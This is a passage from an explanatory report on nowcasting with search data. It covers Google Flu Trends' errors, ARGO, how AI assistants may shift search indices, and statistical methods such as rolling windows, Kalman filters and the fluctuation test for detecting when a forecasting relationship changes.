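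In the 2012–13 season, the error was in the opposite direction, with an estimated national peak of 10.6% of doctor visits against an official 6.1%. The R² for that season was still 0.90, because it measures how closely two series move together and is unaffected by a difference in scale.

### What went wrong

Google blamed Google Flu Trends' overestimates on news coverage that prompted healthy people to search for flu, a risk that Ginsberg and colleagues had mentioned in 2009. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubted that this was the main cause. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and were already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, well before the heavy coverage.

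They also point out that the 2009 model still worked during the media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is weaker, because Google had used data from both periods to build that model.

Lazer and colleagues emphasise what they call "algorithm dynamics" and "big data hubris". The first refers to changes in Google's search engine that affect what people search for. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 it announced that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu, although the second came too late to explain the first overestimates. Outsiders could not test the explanation properly because Google did not release the raw data.

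Critics accused Google of hubris for estimating flu without recent CDC figures. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, confirms that Google retrained the original model only once a year and did not give it official data during the season. Yet the errors were predictable, since an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next. A forecaster who knew the recent errors could have subtracted much of the bias.

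### What recent official data repaired

Google revised Flu Trends in 2013 to dampen spikes linked to news coverage, but its estimate of the next season's peak was still about 30% too high. Lazer and colleagues showed that adding recent CDC data and the model's own past errors would have cut the average error over 30 weeks from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. The national improvement was not statistically significant (p < 0.20), but the improvement across ten regions was highly significant.

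*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) introduces ARGO, a model that combines past CDC data with up to 100 individual search terms. Each week, ARGO refits its equation to the previous two years of data and uses LASSO to select terms, keeping 14 on average. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the RMSE from repeating the previous week's official figure, so values below 1 are improvements. The model in the third column uses the official figures from the previous three weeks.

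| Season | Flu Trends | Past official data | Past official data + Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Adding official data to Flu Trends removed most of its error in the two bad seasons, but the combined model was still less accurate in those seasons than official data alone. Its two-year window adapts slowly to a sudden change, and because it uses a single search series, it cannot drop only the terms that have stopped working. ARGO can drop individual terms, and it beat official data alone in every season, although part of its advantage may come from using flu levels from up to a year earlier. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and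 Kou, 2019) extended the approach to US regions and reported errors 30% lower than those of the best alternative tested.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that the original service was more useful than its reputation suggests. They corrected its estimates with a random forest that used official and search-based figures from the preceding three weeks. This lowered the mean squared error by 44% in four ordinary seasons and by 80% in 2012–13 (about 25% and 55% in RMSE). The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's first published figures, which it later revises. Google closed the public service in August 2015 and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that specialist institutions would take over the work.

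### Sources of change in economic forecasts

A search term used to predict policy uncertainty can acquire a new meaning. In the United States, "shutdown" mostly referred to a closure of the federal government until spring 2020, when it also came to mean the closure of shops and schools. If the term's coefficient had been estimated on budget disputes, searches about the pandemic would then enter the forecast as if they were about the budget.

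A single event can also lead many people to search for a term out of curiosity. Suppose a search index is about one point from its average in each of 59 months, but in the 60th a popular film about a bank collapse pushes it 20 points above average. Least squares weights each month by the square of that distance, so the film month gets 400 of the total weight of 459. If uncertainty does not respond to the film, the estimated coefficient falls to about 13% of its true value.

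People also learn from their earlier searches. Someone who looked up the debt ceiling during the 2011 dispute had less reason to do so during the next one. The same amount of uncertainty may therefore produce fewer searches each time, in which case a model fitted to the first dispute will underestimate uncertainty in the next.

The relationship can also change because Google changes how it collects data. Djorno and colleagues cite evidence that the January 2022 change raised reported search volumes. If a model kept its old coefficients, its forecasts would then have shifted for no economic reason.

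The newspaper coverage behind the forecast target, the EPU index, can also change. Because Baker and colleagues scale each newspaper by its volatility up to 2009, a newspaper whose coverage later becomes twice as volatile contributes twice as much to the index's movements. The index's relationship with searches may then weaken even if the public searches as before.

A crisis can change which predictors matter. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, so the rate could predict little in those years. Search data became more useful for forecasting euro area GDP during the 2008–09 recession, but added little in the calm years from 2014 to 2016.

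### AI answers and assistants

AI assistants may be changing how often people use search engines and what they type. The evidence on search behaviour is recent, and no known study has tested how these changes affect forecasts of policy uncertainty.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) follows 45,386 households around the launch of ChatGPT's search feature. The share using ChatGPT on a desktop computer rose from 4.6% in October 2024 to a peak of about 7.9%, while the share using Google stayed near 49%. This suggests that few households had abandoned Google. But a household that cut its Google searches from 20 a week to 5 would still count as a Google user, and the figures leave out phones. They also mainly cover October 2024 to February 2025, when OpenAI was introducing the feature, and habits may have changed considerably since.

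*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examines AI Overviews, the summaries that Google introduced above its search results in 2024. In one month of browsing data from 900 US adults, pages with these summaries had fewer clicks, and users were more likely to end their session there. This is only an association, since AI Overviews may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading. If the summaries satisfy people sooner, they could reduce follow-up searches, which often contain the more specific terms that forecasters use.

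Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, so when AI assistants replace some searches, the effect on a search index depends on which ones they replace. Suppose 6,000 of 150 million searches concern a policy, or 40 per million. If AI assistants replace a fifth of all searches, including a fifth of those about the policy, the share does not change. If they replace half of the policy searches but still only a fifth of the total, the share falls to 25 per million. The index would drop by 37.5% even if the public were as worried as before.

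Longer, more conversational queries may weaken the relationship less, because Google Trends includes queries with extra words before or after the search term. For example, "will the new tariff raise car prices" still counts towards "tariff". Flu Trends used exact queries, which made it more sensitive to changes in wording.

Language models may also help forecasters handle new wording. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (Mulc and Steele, 2024) uses them to turn search terms into numbers that summarise search activity, and estimates US car sales and flu rates from searches alone. A new phrase should get numbers similar to those of older phrases with the same meaning, so the forecaster might not need to add it by hand. But the method needs data on a very large number of terms, and estimates from searches alone may share the main weakness of Flu Trends.

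### The choice between short and long windows

A rolling window uses only recent months to estimate the model, so old relationships eventually stop affecting the estimates. A longer window gives more precise coefficients but adapts more slowly, because it may include months when the relationship was different.

Suppose a rise of one standard deviation in searches originally adds 10 points to next month's uncertainty index, and other influences have a standard deviation of 20 points. For one covariate and a window of n months, the squared error added by using the wrong coefficient is roughly:

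(average true coefficient in the window − current true coefficient)² + 20² / (n − 2)

The table compares forecasts from a 12-month window and a 60-month window, the average of those two forecasts, and a forecast that doesn't use search data. Every figure excludes an unavoidable squared error of 400.

| Searches' effect on the index | 12 months | 60 months | Average of both | No searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
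| Still 10 points | 40 | 7 | 15 | 100 |
| Fell to 5 points a year ago | 40 | 23 | 19 | 25 |
| Fell to zero 6 months ago | 65 | 88 | 64 | 0 |
| Fell to zero a year ago | 40 | 71 | 31 | 0 |
| Fell to zero 3 years ago | 40 | 23 | 19 | 0 |

The long window is better if the effect is stable, and also a year after the effect has halved. A year after a change, the short window is better only if the effect has changed by more than about 7 points. After the effect halves, the short window does worse than ignoring searches, although searches still have predictive value.

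More covariates make short windows much less attractive. With ten covariates, estimation error would add about 20% to the unavoidable squared error in a 60-month window, but 1,000% in a 12-month window. Shrinkage would reduce both figures.

The length of the training window can also affect how useful searches appear. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* combined Flu Trends with past flu levels in a constantly updated model. Searches reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the window's length. Forecasters should therefore choose the length using only data from before the test.

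### Changing coefficients, terms and weights

Instead of dropping old months abruptly, a forecaster can let the coefficient drift:

b(t) = b(t−1) + u(t)

The Kalman filter then updates b after each new observation. In the example above, if searches are one standard deviation from their average each month and the random change u is typically 2 points, the latest month eventually gets a weight of about 10% in the estimate of b. If u is typically half a point, the weight is about 2.5%. A few hundred months of noisy data may not be enough to tell which value is right, and Besher and colleagues got more accurate forecasts with fixed coefficients.

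Re-selecting the terms can remove those that have lost their meaning and add new ones. ARGO shows that this can work, but its candidate list stayed fixed after 2010, so it could drop an outdated term but not add a new one. A wider list would solve that problem but make chance matches more likely. Finding candidates has also become harder since 2019, when Google closed Correlate, a tool that found searches resembling a given series.

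Averaging forecasts is a simple precaution when the forecaster doesn't know whether the relationship has changed. In the table, the average of the two windows is more accurate than either window in every case where the effect changed, though only barely six months after the effect fell to zero. When the effect is stable, the average has a larger error than the better window alone. The forecaster can also include a no-covariate forecast in the average, which limits the error when searches stop being predictive but gives up some accuracy when they still are.

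### Testing whether the advantage has changed

An average over the whole test can hide a change in accuracy. If searches reduce the squared error by 100 in the first half and raise it by 100 in the second, the average gain is zero. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed their fluctuation test for this situation. It applies the Diebold-Mariano formula to each run of m consecutive forecasts, with d as the reduction in squared error from searches and V as its variance over the whole test:

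F = (average of d over the run) / √(V / m)

The forecaster plots F over time and checks whether it ever crosses a critical value. This value is higher than usual because the test examines many overlapping runs. At the 5% level, it is about 3.0 when each run contains 30% of the forecasts, compared with 1.96 for a single run chosen in advance.

Suppose there are 155 monthly forecasts, each run contains 48 of them, and d has a standard deviation of 400 and is uncorrelated across months. The average gain in at least one run must then exceed about 174 to be significant, whereas 113 would be enough for a single run chosen in advance. The test can therefore miss a real but moderate change.

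A significant result means that the two models were not equally accurate throughout. One model may have had a constant advantage, so the forecaster needs the plot to see whether the advantage faded or reversed. The test assumes a training window of limited length, so it does not suit a model that keeps adding months without dropping any.

A change also takes time to detect, especially at long horizons. With one-month forecasts of the EPU index, the first error after a change is known about a month later. With 24-month forecasts, it is known two years later, and even a short rolling window has to use searches that are at least two years old.
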